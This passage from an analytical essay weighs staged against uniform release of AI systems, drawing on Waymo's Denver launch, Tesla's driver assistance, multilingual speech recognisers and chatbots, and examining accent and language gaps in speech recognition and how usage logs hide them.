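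A deployer can guard against a mild winter by requiring a set number of miles on snow instead of a set period of testing. Denver passed under a rule of "test for one winter", but if the rule had been "test over 20,000 miles of snow-covered road, at least 5,000 of them in Denver", the cars would probably have had to wait for another winter. Waymo could still have opened in dry weather and kept the service closed in snow, combining a staged rollout with a geofence. It may be doing this, but TNW reports that when Waymo opened in Denver, it did not say whether the cars would drive in snow.

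The winter of 2026–27 has provided little evidence so far. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reports that driverless testing began there in October. In November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described snow and ice there as a future test for both Waymo and Tesla. Waymo's pauses in the Bay Area were for rainstorms, so they don't show how its cars handle snow. This will be the first Denver winter with paying passengers in the cars. The useful figures there would be the number of snowy days the cars ran, the number they stayed parked, and the failures per mile on the snowy days they ran.

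### What regulators asked for

Colorado's regulators had little power to insist on a winter test. A 2017 state law requires companies only to obey state and federal driving laws, Axios reports, and bars cities and counties from adding their own rules. Hoodline's *Snow Or No, Waymo Robotaxis Set To Invade Denver Streets* (2026), written with AI assistance, claims that regulators would not approve full commercial service until they had seen how the cars handled ice and snow. That is doubtful, because the same article says the state's Public Utilities Commission steps in only after Waymo starts carrying passengers. If regulators did set that condition, Waymo met it after one unusually mild winter.

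The commission's known plans were more modest. It intended to license Waymo, require insurance and demand a report within 30 days of any crash that injured someone or did more than $5,000 of damage. Such reports can help a regulator decide when to order a company to pull back, although 30 days is more than half the length of Denver's employee stage. They do not set a threshold for the company to meet before it expands. Under this rule, Waymo would not have to report a taxi that blocked a junction in the snow for an hour unless the taxi also caused a crash.

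The Minneapolis city council tried to keep Waymo's cars in the supervised stage. Waymo was still testing there in September 2026 when council members proposed requiring a human monitor, citing safety and the incomes of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). The council passed an ordinance by 7 votes to 6 on 1 October, but the mayor vetoed it the next day and the veto stood (Mill City Hall, *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy*, 2026). The two reasons for the ordinance call for different rules. A safety requirement can end when the cars meet a threshold, such as driving well in snow, but meeting it would not protect drivers' incomes.

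### When a threshold becomes a date

Critics of staged rollout suspect that companies expand on schedule regardless of the results. By the time the results of a stage arrive, a company may have announced the next city, hired staff there and signed up thousands of customers. Delay is then expensive, and a rival may be about to open in the same place. If the threshold for expanding is private, the company can lower it without outsiders noticing.

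Waymo's conduct in Denver does not show whether this happened there. Metzger reports that in September 2025 the company planned to open "early in 2026", though The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that it had committed only to some time in 2026. By March 2026 the plan was "later this year", and rides began that September. If the earlier target was firm, Waymo let it slip by several months, which a company driven purely by dates would have tried hard to avoid. But the delay could have come from a missed safety threshold or from the supply of new vans.

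The mild winter is more awkward for Waymo, which said in March that its plans were unchanged even though so little snow had fallen in Denver. Waymo may have already met its threshold for snow by driving in other cities, or it may have intended to keep its cars off snowy roads and not needed a threshold yet. Either would be a good reason to continue. But Waymo has not published what result would have stopped the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had one of these reasons or was just keeping to its schedule.

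The technology changes every few months, so a company may not be able to choose sensible thresholds a year ahead. It can revise them, as long as it publishes the new figure and the reason before it looks at the results. Publishing thresholds would also reduce the need to trust each company's character. Morteza Lahijanian, who develops algorithms for autonomy at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Denver Gazette that Waymo had succeeded partly by being slower and more careful than companies rushing out products that weren't ready, but those companies can also call their launches staged.

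## The case for uniform release

Supporters of uniform release would offer a system to everyone at once, despite its flaws, and let people decide whether it is good enough for their purposes. They argue that a poor service may be better than what people have now, which may be nothing, and that wide use may produce the data needed to improve the service. They also argue that delays usually fall on people whom companies already serve last, and that limiting a general-purpose chatbot by language makes little sense because speakers of any language can type into it.

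### When the alternative is nothing

Many languages have few written records, so their stories and political speeches survive as recordings that nobody can search. In *Omnilingual ASR*, a paper on Meta's open speech recogniser, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) argue that even modest transcription could transform what these communities can do, and that leaving a language out "is itself a decision".

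How useful an error-prone system is depends on the task. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 30% of words wrong, with each error independent of the others. A historian searching a recording for a village that the speaker names four times has a 99% chance of finding at least one mention (1 − 0.3⁴). A nurse who dictates a ten-word instruction has only a 3% chance of getting an error-free transcript (0.7¹⁰). In practice, the historian's chance is lower, because a recogniser that hasn't learned the village's name will tend to miss it every time. But the historian can check results against the recording, and a wrong one wastes only a few minutes.

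Some output is too poor for any purpose. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 121% on Bambara, a West African language. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. A person who cannot read Bambara might mistake such a transcript for a real one. The argument from access is therefore strong when a system is mediocre rather than useless and its users can check the results, and it gets weaker as either condition fails.

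### Two speech recognisers released to everyone

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 as a model anyone could download. Its paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), reported error rates for each language, including the high ones. The large-v2 version had a word error rate of 5.6% on Spanish and 103.4% on Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers.

The amount of training speech accounts for much of this spread. The table shows the paper's error rates for large-v2 alongside the training hours that Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025) list in *Beyond WER*.

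| Language | Hours of training speech | WER |
|---|---|---|
| English | More than 430,000 | 9.4% |
| Spanish | 11,100 | 5.6% |
| Italian | 2,585 | 7.1% |
| Finnish | 1,066 | 14.4% |
| Hungarian | 379 | 19.7% |
| Welsh | 73 | 34.2% |
| Estonian | 41 | 35.1% |

The test recordings differ between languages, which may be why English does worse than Spanish despite having about forty times as much training speech. Even so, below the top rows, a larger model clearly helped some languages and not others. The word error rate for Welsh fell from 102% with the smallest version of Whisper to 34% with large-v2, while the rate for Bengali hardly changed.

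Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier speech recogniser had covered. Keren and colleagues mostly report its character error rate (CER), which is usually lower than the word error rate (WER). For example, *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a WER of 78.8% and a CER of 30.5% on Yoruba. Omnilingual's figures therefore look better than they should beside the Whisper figures in the table. In a fairer comparison, which ran both systems on the same recordings in 81 languages, the largest Omnilingual model had an average CER of 5.6%, against 22.6% for Whisper large-v3, and did better in 65 of the languages.

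Meta's headline result is a character error rate (CER) of 10% or less in 78% of 1,570 languages. The success rate is much lower among languages whose speakers most need the system. Only 195 (36%) of the 546 languages with under ten hours of training speech had a CER below 10%. Results also vary between languages with similar amounts of data. The largest model had a CER of 1.3% on Puno Quechua, from Peru, with 9.9 hours of training speech, and 38.9% on Eloyi, from Nigeria, with 7.6 hours.

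Because both companies let anyone download their models, outsiders could test them in harder conditions. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested one of Omnilingual's faster models on unscripted speech in 14 African languages. Its WER averaged 32%, ranging from 8% on Swahili to 56% on Fulani. Meta's most accurate models would probably have done somewhat better. Swahili speakers have good reason to be glad that Meta didn't delay the release until its models worked well in Fulani, though Fulani speakers have gained rather little from a model with such a high error rate.

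### Does use lead to repair?

The second argument is that the system will improve in a setting where it performs poorly once people there start using it, because the deployer can train the next version on their recordings and corrections.

For usage data to improve a bad service, people have to keep using it, the deployer has to collect what they say or correct, and somebody has to pay for turning that into training data. Suppose one user in a thousand reports an error. A language with 50 million users would yield 50,000 reports, while one with 20,000 would yield 20, or 10 if half the users gave up. Ten reports may alert the deployer to a problem, but they are far too few to train a speech recogniser.

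Omnilingual's gains in its newest languages came instead from recordings that Meta's project paid native speakers to make. Local organisations recruited the speakers, with an initial target of ten people for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages. Contractors had more than 1,500 prompts, so speakers could skip any that bored them. Keren and colleagues then trained one model with these recordings and another without them. In languages that only these recordings covered, the average character error rate was 22.6% with them and 47.0% without. In 13 languages that other collections already included, it was 11.5% with them and 39.5% without. The test recordings came from the same project, which favours the model trained on it, but the improvement is large and didn't depend on anybody having used an earlier version.

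Other work suggests that deliberate training improves performance. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared three models after further training on six African languages. Microsoft's Phi-4, which initially supported only eight languages, had the lowest character error rate in four of the six, ahead of a Meta model that initially supported more than 1,100. In the Bambara tests, Meta's models did far better than Whisper after training on what the paper calls a "negligible amount" of Bambara. The number of speakers matters less, as Kantharuban and colleagues found for dialects.

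Having few users means having little data, but a small amount of well-chosen data can be enough. Money and attention are scarcer. Keren and colleagues point out that better results in a small language rarely improve scores on widely used tests, so researchers get little credit for the work. Uniform release does not change that, and a deployer that can say it already supports a language may feel less pressure to make its system work well in that language.

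The argument that release helps repair weak performance is stronger for open release, because other people can improve the model themselves. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's smallest Omnilingual model on just 7.2 hours of speech in Ahlon, a language of Togo, and cut its character error rate from 44.3% to 18.8%. Training a model of that size took about an hour on 32 processors. A university could afford to do the same for a language that Meta never works on again. The drawback is that Meta receives no recordings from copies people run on their own computers.

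Companies with a commercial interest in a setting are more likely to learn from use there. A carmaker whose customers drive through snow every winter can collect data from those drives and has a reason to improve how its system handles snow. Complaints can also prompt a company to act, as the protest from Karnataka did, though a chief minister can get a response more easily than most people whose posts are mistranslated.

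### Who waits

Staged rollouts tend to start where customers are rich and data is plentiful. If a company adds one group of languages every six months, speakers in the tenth group wait four and a half years longer than those in the first. By then the company may have replaced the system and started again with the first group. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a rule that requires evidence before each step favours places where evidence is easy to collect.

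Delaying release can do lasting harm. Keren and colleagues argue that young people may turn to a dominant language if it is the only one their phones support, leaving fewer speakers for a later system to serve. This is plausible, but error rates cannot show how often it happens or whether a recogniser would prevent it.

However, a system released to everyone on the same day may not work for everyone that day. Spanish and Bengali speakers received Whisper large-v2 at the same time, but Bengali speakers still had to wait for a tool as useful as the one Spanish speakers got. A chart of supported languages would not have shown that wait. The argument from delay is strongest against holding back a system that already works tolerably. Where the system doesn't work, launching earlier shortens the wait only if it leads to earlier fixes.

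A company could treat everyone alike by delaying the Spanish release until the Bengali version was ready. That would give it a strong reason to fix the Bengali version, but Spanish speakers would have to wait for a product that was ready for them, and few supporters of uniform release would want that.

### Chatbots in two hundred languages

A company can restrict driverless cars to Denver because each car has a physical location. Restricting a chatbot by language is harder, because a model trained on text from across the web can produce something in hundreds of languages, and its users mix them. Someone might ask in Kannada about an English contract, or paste in a letter written half in Hausa. A block on Kannada would keep the first person from getting help with the contract, even though the model handles English very well. It would also restrict access by a trait closely tied to ethnicity,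 which a company should hesitate to do without strong evidence of harm.

Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, examined what happens without such blocks. They gave five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba several kinds of task, including telling a short story, translating and writing a program from a description, in 203 languages. The models were told they could refuse any task they could not do reliably. They still typically attempted more than 94% of the tasks, and often more than 98%, but far fewer of their answers were correct.

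The models' descriptions of their own abilities were also unreliable. Mukherjee and colleagues prompted each model, in 20 wordings, to list the languages it supported. Llama 4 Maverick's lists ranged from one language to 183. The researchers then had the models write a sentence in each language they had listed and used a separate program to identify the language of each sentence. English was the only language that Llama both listed and wrote recognisably every time.

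The results may overstate the problems people encounter in everyday use. The researchers translated their prompts by machine, so poor translations may have caused some of the bad answers, and companies have released stronger models since the study appeared in spring 2026. The models also did similarly well in long pieces of writing across languages with moderate or plentiful data, with differences mainly in the languages with the least data.

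The study weakens the case for offering a chatbot in every language without comment, but it is not much of an argument for blocking languages. A wrong answer does the most harm when it looks like a good one, and a warning deals with that while leaving the service available. Mukherjee and colleagues want providers to go further and have models decline languages outside a published list. As with translation, that seems too strict for casual use, though reasonable for medical or legal advice. (Whether models also answer dangerous requests more readily in some languages is a separate reason for limits.)

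### Tesla's human safeguard

Tesla offers its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), across the United States rather than only in selected cities. The name is misleading because a person has to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary. In principle, this supervision makes uniform release much safer, because a local driver can see ice on a bend in Montana and brake even if Tesla didn't anticipate it.

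This is also why Tesla's record cannot show whether a driverless car could safely go everywhere. It measures the car and the driver together. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them. Together they crash once every 100,000 miles. Now suppose the system improves tenfold, but the driver gets bored as a result and catches only 90% of its mistakes. They still crash once every 100,000 miles, although without a driver the first system would crash every 1,000 miles and the second every 10,000.

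The safeguard can also fail when it is most needed, because fog and low sun impair people's vision as well as cameras. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covered 2.88 million cars. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of an October 2025 wire report, the regulator had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, such as running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. These included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people. NHTSA also planned to examine how the system behaves at railway crossings. The second investigation was a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall, and its figures are counts, not rates per mile.

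Fatal crashes have continued to come to light. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that Tesla's data showed its driver assistance was on when one of its cars crossed a highway median and killed a man. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, added three cases from federal filings. Autopilot is Tesla's simpler assistance system, so some of these cases may not involve FSD. A system can also be on during a crash that it didn't cause. The public versions of the federal records are redacted, which makes both points hard to judge.

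Tesla gave up uniform release when it removed the driver. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the company began commercial service on 3 September with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, and planned to add vehicles and places gradually. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. A limited supply of new cars may partly explain the slow start. Still, Tesla's two launches fit the view that a human safeguard makes a wide release tolerable, and they offer little support for releasing driverless cars everywhere at once.

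### Release with and without disclosure

Uniform release relies on people to judge a service for themselves, so they need to know how well it works in their own setting. Whisper was released with error rates for each language. The five chatbots that Mukherjee and colleagues tested had no complete list of supported languages, and Tesla's redacted crash records give drivers and other road users less information. All were released widely, but only Whisper's release gave Bengali speakers a fair chance of finding out in advance that the service would fail.

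Even then, she would have had to look in the appendix of a research paper. Software developers read such tables, but most people use a recogniser inside an app, where they see a menu of languages. That menu can mislead them. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which compares dictation systems, reports that Meta's system had no option for Urdu but transcribed it anyway, so an Urdu speaker would see the result only after talking. Its WER was 87% on 20 Urdu clips, compared with 15% on Hindi, which sounds very similar. The system may have been writing Urdu in the Hindi script, which would make nearly every word count as wrong.

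Published error rates can also mislead people who do read them, because a rate measured on one kind of speech may not hold for another. When Awobade and colleagues tested the Omnilingual model on spontaneous speech instead of mostly read speech, its word error rate rose from 25% to 50% on Hausa but fell from 14% to 8% on Swahili.

Meta has since tried a simpler form of disclosure. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the paper for a model that runs on personal computers, sorts the model's languages into 88 with "strong" support and 49 with "usable" support. These labels are easier to understand than a WER, and an app could show them beside each language in its menu. But a language can be usable for one job and not for another. Meta built the model to carry out tasks with software tools, such as searching and sending messages, and the paper's multilingual test of such tasks covers only ten languages.

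A useful warning would appear when the user chooses a language or task, be written in a language the user reads, and suggest what to do. For Fulani dictation, it might say, "About half the words may be wrong. Play the recording before you rely on this." A deployer could test the warning by showing it to only some users and comparing what share of each group checks the text before sending it. If the warning did not change how many users checked, publishing the error rate would not have made the release an informed one.

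Disclosure to users also does little for everyone else. A Tesla owner can read the crash figures and decide to drive without assistance in fog, but a cyclist on the same road can't make that choice. Similarly, Siddaramaiah wasn't relying on Meta's translation of his post, which wrongly said he had died. A label might have made readers doubt the translation, but he would still have had to correct it.

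## Speech recognition gaps and why deployers miss them

A deployer can only warn people about a weakness it has noticed, and weaknesses in speech recognition are easy to miss. Outside researchers publicised the best-known one. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran matched samples of interviews with Black and white Americans through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to the summary in Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*.

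Recognisers have improved a lot since then. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports that the top systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, now have an average WER of about 4.4%. The best system gets about 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5–12% in spontaneous speech. These averages don't show which speakers benefited.

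### English accents and dialects

Many new recognisers use a large language model to turn sound into text. Because these models learn mainly from standard written English, they might "correct" a dialect into something the speaker didn't say. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested for this in nine openly available recognisers. One had no language model, three were versions of OpenAI's Whisper, which learns which wording is likely from transcripts, and five used a separate large language model. In one test collection, Americans of seven ethnic groups read the same sentences, so differences in wording cannot explain the gaps between groups. The table shows the WER for five of the nine recognisers.

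| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference in points | Black rate ÷ white rate | Worst ÷ best of seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 (no language model) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Granite-Speech 8B (large language model) | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
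| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (large language model) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Black speakers had the highest WER with all nine recognisers. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that large language models do not widen racial gaps, because the ratios in the last column are no higher for the new systems than for Whisper. But that conclusion depends on the measure. Whisper large-v3 has a high ratio because it did far better with Asian speakers (3.3%) than with white or Black speakers, whose rates did not differ significantly from each other. If we compare only Black and white speakers, as Koenecke did, the gap is much wider with Qwen3-ASR than with Whisper large-v3. The systems were also trained on different recordings, so the language model may not be the cause of that difference.

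Qwen3-ASR still transcribes Black speakers more accurately than any of the other eight systems does. For someone dictating a letter, their own error rate matters more than the gap between groups. But if an employer uses transcripts to compare job applicants, the gap can do harm even when everyone's error rate is fairly low. This is why Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing each group's word error rate as well as a measure of the disparity.

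Whether a gap appears to be growing also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten recognisers on more than 300 varieties of English and found that the relative gap between native and non-native speakers widens as systems improve. In one collection, where everyone reads the same paragraph, the smallest Whisper model had a WER of 3.6% for native speakers and 11.9% for non-native speakers, while the large model had 0.9% and 4.2%. The ratio rose from 3.3 to 4.7, but the difference fell from 8.3 points to 3.3, and non-native speakers had the larger gain in correctly recognised words.

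With Qwen3-ASR, one of the best open recognisers, the measured gaps in English are now roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. The smallest is between Indian and American accents in a second collection that Ginjala and colleagues used (error rates of 7.8% and 5.8%), and the largest is between Scottish and General American speech in the call-centre test by Beck and colleagues. Both tests used fairly clean recordings. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, the error rate for Indian accents rose to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%.

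Other systems have much larger gaps. Metzger and colleagues compared a standard accent with the worst-served accent in each of eight collections. The gap averaged 9 to 26 points, depending on the collection, over systems from 2021 to 2025, and it narrowed reliably in only two collections.

A new version can also raise the error rate for some speakers while lowering the average. On the collection with Indian accents, the overall WER fell from 12.6% with Whisper medium to 11.0% with Whisper large-v3, but the rate for Indian-accented speech rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. About half of the large model's errors on that speech were words nobody had said. Some were phrases repeated over and over, and a few were fluent but made up. In one case, the model transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

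Changing supplier carries the same risk. Metzger and colleagues found that moving from Whisper to Meta's MMS model in 2023 would have raised the WER by 65 points for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, on one list of simple sentences. This is less surprising than it looks, because Meta had built MMS to cover more languages. The increase was much smaller for mainstream American speakers, so a deployer that checked only American speech could easily have missed the problem.

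### Vowels behind the errors

Pronunciation explains at least some of the gap. Scott and colleagues tested the 2022 versions of recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on 16 people from the Pacific Northwest, who read words from a list in the phrase "write ___ today". Everyone used the same sentence structure and word list, so grammar and vocabulary could not cause the differences. The average word error rate (WER) was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. The gap varied by company. Apple's system had a WER of 24% for African American speakers and 14% for white speakers, while IBM's had 21% for both.

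The researchers then compared linguists' notes on how each word sounded with the dictionary pronunciation of the word the system wrote. If a speaker pronounces "pen" like "pin" and the system writes "pin", the vowel probably caused the error. For African American speakers, errors were most closely tied to pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike and to keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct, which many people in the region don't do. When the researchers checked 200 errors by ear and on sound graphs, about 85% contained the suspected feature.

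The test had only four speakers per group, and its word list was designed to bring out such contrasts. In conversation, a phrase like "hand me a pen" gives a recogniser more context than "write pen today". Still, the result suggests that developers could collect recordings that contain these vowels, which might reduce the errors. More text in African American English would do little to help.

### Fifteen languages in India

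Gaps between languages are much larger than those between English accents. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recognisers on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations with 36,691 speakers in 15 languages. They drew the recordings from 139 regional clusters in proportion to population. Indian languages often allow several spellings of a word, especially one borrowed from English, so the researchers accepted any valid spelling. This makes the error rates below lower than an ordinary WER would be.

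| Recogniser | Hindi | Kannada | Malayalam | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 16.3% | 18.9% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 19.9% | 21.7% | 18.4% | 25.6% |
| Meta Omnilingual 7B | 13.7% | 39.2% | 52.0% | 31.4% | 48.2% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 84.2% | 97.0% | 49.0% | 60.4% |

Sarvam, an Indian company, had the lowest error rate in most of the 15 languages and stayed below 20%, a common rule of thumb for a usable transcript, in 13 of them. Gemini 3 Pro was usually close behind, so a global company can do well in these languages. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so the exact figures may be out of date. Gemini also helped compile the list of valid spellings, which may have favoured Google slightly.

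Even the best systems made four or five times as many errors in Maithili as in Hindi. Maithili has many millions of speakers, so the problem isn't confined to tiny communities.

A separate score for each language still hides regional differences. Averaged over four recognisers that support all 15 languages, the error rate ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Part of that spread is due to the languages spoken in each district. But location is a poor guide to how well speech recognition will work for someone, because people move. Error rates were 55–65% for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, who lived in Tamil Nadu, in the far south, while the best systems had about 17% on Chhattisgarhi overall.

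Short and noisy recordings were harder too. Amazon's error rate was 10.5% on clips longer than five seconds and 18.7% on clips shorter than two. Voice menus rely on short answers, so a deployer that tests a menu on long conversations will probably overestimate how well it works.

Some languages have no good speech recognition yet. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)* (2026) tested models in three Ghanaian languages for a service that gives health information to teenagers. Models built for Dagbani, Ewe or Twi had word error rates of 54–75%, while Google's general-purpose Gemma models ranged from 97% to 337%. The tests used only 50 recordings per collection, so the rates are approximate, but the true rates are almost certainly too high for medical questions.

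### Speech that people mishear too

A high word error rate (WER) doesn't always mean a system transcribes a group's speech less accurately than a human listener would. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on speech by children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners overall and better in some cases.

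Huisman (2026), in *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, had twenty adults each transcribe 40 short clips of children aged 7 to 11. The adults had a word error rate of 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google's telephone recogniser and 18.5% for a Dutch university model. Neither difference from the adults' rate was statistically significant. Parents did no better than other adults.

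The listeners were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they heard each clip only once. In a small pilot, one person's WER fell from 20.4% to 13.7% when they heard the clips up to three times, though the clips were already familiar by then. In a real conversation, an adult would ask the child to say it again. The sample was also so small that individual speakers could strongly affect the results, and the two worst-transcribed sentences came from the same nine-year-old.

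These results suggest that human performance is a useful benchmark. If native listeners also get 17% of words wrong, a deployer should not expect a recogniser to reach 3%, and a button for repeating or correcting the answer may help more than another year of training. If local listeners understand nearly everything and the recogniser doesn't, better recordings or training could close the gap. The listeners need to be local because someone unfamiliar with Jamaican Patois, for example, would be a poor benchmark for a Patois recogniser.

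Extra training on a group's speech doesn't always produce the best recogniser for that group. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) found that general multilingual models recognised older Dutch adults' speech better than models with additional training on older people's speech.

Huisman also noticed that the listeners left out many more words than the recognisers did, probably because the listeners wrote nothing when they were unsure. Recognisers usually write their best guess. A reader can see a gap in a transcript and ask about it, but can easily miss a wrong word that fits the sentence.

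### Inside Whisper's decoder

Liang and colleagues studied how these guesses arise in Whisper. Whisper writes a transcript in pieces, each a word or part of a word. At each step its decoder, which produces the text, gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A method called beam search keeps several partial transcripts and finally picks the one with the highest overall probability.

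The researchers took about ten minutes of speech in each of 20 languages and proceeded as follows:

1. They told Whisper large-v2 which language it was hearing and had it transcribe the speech.
2. They went back through each transcript step by step. At every step they gave the decoder the audio and the pieces it had already written, and recorded the 50 likeliest next pieces.
3. They lined up the result with the correct transcript and noted where each correct piece stood in the list of 50. A piece that was missing from the list, or that Whisper had skipped, counted as rank 51.
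4. They averaged the ranks for each language.

In one Turkish recording, the speaker said "Silahlar" ("weapons"), but Whisper wrote "Selamun Aleykum" ("peace be upon you"). The correct word is made up of the pieces "Sil", "ah" and "lar". Whisper ranked "Sil" first, but its search chose "S", which led to a more likely transcript overall. Whisper then ranked "ah" fifth and "lar" seventh. The average rank for the recording, including punctuation and technical markers, was 10.1, but it would be 3.3 without a single skipped marker that was counted as 51.

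Liang and colleagues also measured confidence, which is the average probability of the pieces Whisper chose, and entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the alternatives:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate. If two candidates each have a 50% chance, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, because the choice is clearer.

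In languages with less training speech, Whisper ranked the correct token lower, had lower confidence and spread probability more evenly across the options (higher entropy). These differences make it easier for a common phrase to replace the words the speaker said.

The ranks don't show how each mistake began, because one error affects the next. Once Whisper has written "S" instead of "Sil", the piece "ah" is no longer a sensible continuation, so its low rank partly results from the earlier error. The study also left out languages with a WER above 60% and those not written in the Latin alphabet, including the ones Whisper transcribed worst.

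Deployers can calculate confidence and entropy without a correct transcript, so these measures could provide an early warning in places where nobody has checked the output. But a recogniser can assign high confidence to a wrong transcript, so deployers need to compare these figures with some human transcripts before relying on them.

### Why the logs look healthy

A wrong transcript is easier to miss than a driverless car collision, which leaves damage, witnesses and usually a report to a regulator. The transcript leaves none of these, and the speaker may never see it. A clinic might receive a caller's symptoms with one word changed, while the caller assumes the message got through.

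The OECD runs a public monitor of harm from AI. Its machine-generated entry on the Indian results, *Global AI Speech Recognition Models Fail Indian Languages, Impacting Critical Services*, classifies them as a hazard rather than an incident because no actual harm had been reported. That follows the monitor's definitions, but when so few people are in a position to report harm, the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred.

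Users also hide failures by working around them. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-served dialects in four parts of the United States between 2023 and 2025. The participants were mainly Black people in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. 83% said they repeated themselves when voice technology failed to understand them. At the three sites where the survey offered more detailed options, 73% said they spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 67% enunciated more. About a quarter of all participants said they imitated the voice assistant.

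Some people changed their accent altogether. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Apple's assistant, Siri. Others blamed themselves, even when they knew the technology was at fault. A participant in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language".

Half of the participants said they stopped using the technology when it failed, including 20 of the 25 in Tucson. But everyone in the survey said they used voice technology regularly, so many of those who stopped may have given up on a particular task or product rather than on voice technology as a whole. People who had abandoned it completely were unlikely to be in the sample, which the researchers recruited through community centres, universities and word of mouth. Most people have had to repeat something to a phone, and the survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so it can't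 show how much more often these participants have to deal with such failures.

Such workarounds can make a bad service look good. Suppose a voice menu misunderstands 30% of requests from speakers of one dialect. The speakers repeat those requests in a slower, more standard voice, and the menu misunderstands 20% of the repeats. Only 6% of requests fail twice (0.3 × 0.2), so a log of completed requests shows a 94% success rate, with no record that speakers had to change how they spoke for 30% of requests.

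The deployer's recordings will also contain a lot of this altered speech. If the deployer trains the next version on them, the system may get better at understanding people imitating a standard accent but learn little about how they normally talk. This is another reason to doubt that wide use alone will fix poor recognition in a weak setting.

People who stop using a product disappear from its logs, and those who keep using it aren't necessarily satisfied. Participants on the Gulf Coast were the least likely to stop using the technology, at 36%, but Liang and Wassink found the most self-blame there. A company that looked only at customer retention would have concluded that this group was its most satisfied.

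### Signals that would reveal a gap

Deployers can look for the workarounds directly. Most of the signals below need only small changes to what an app already records.

| What the speaker does | What an ordinary log shows | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request | A completed request | The share of requests that succeed first time |
| Adopts a different voice | A falling error rate | The error rate on each person's earliest recordings |
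| Types the request instead | A completed task | Switches from voice to keyboard within a minute |
| Gives up on voice | One active user fewer | The share of new users still using voice a month later |
| Doesn't notice the error | Nothing unusual | Human transcripts of a random sample of recordings |

The deployer has to break these figures down by setting, or the averaging problem returns. Language is easy to record. Dialect is harder, and guessing someone's ethnicity from their voice would be intrusive. Location is a reasonable way to start dividing the figures, although it would have missed the Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu. A deployer could also invite people to describe their own accent, as some public speech collections do.

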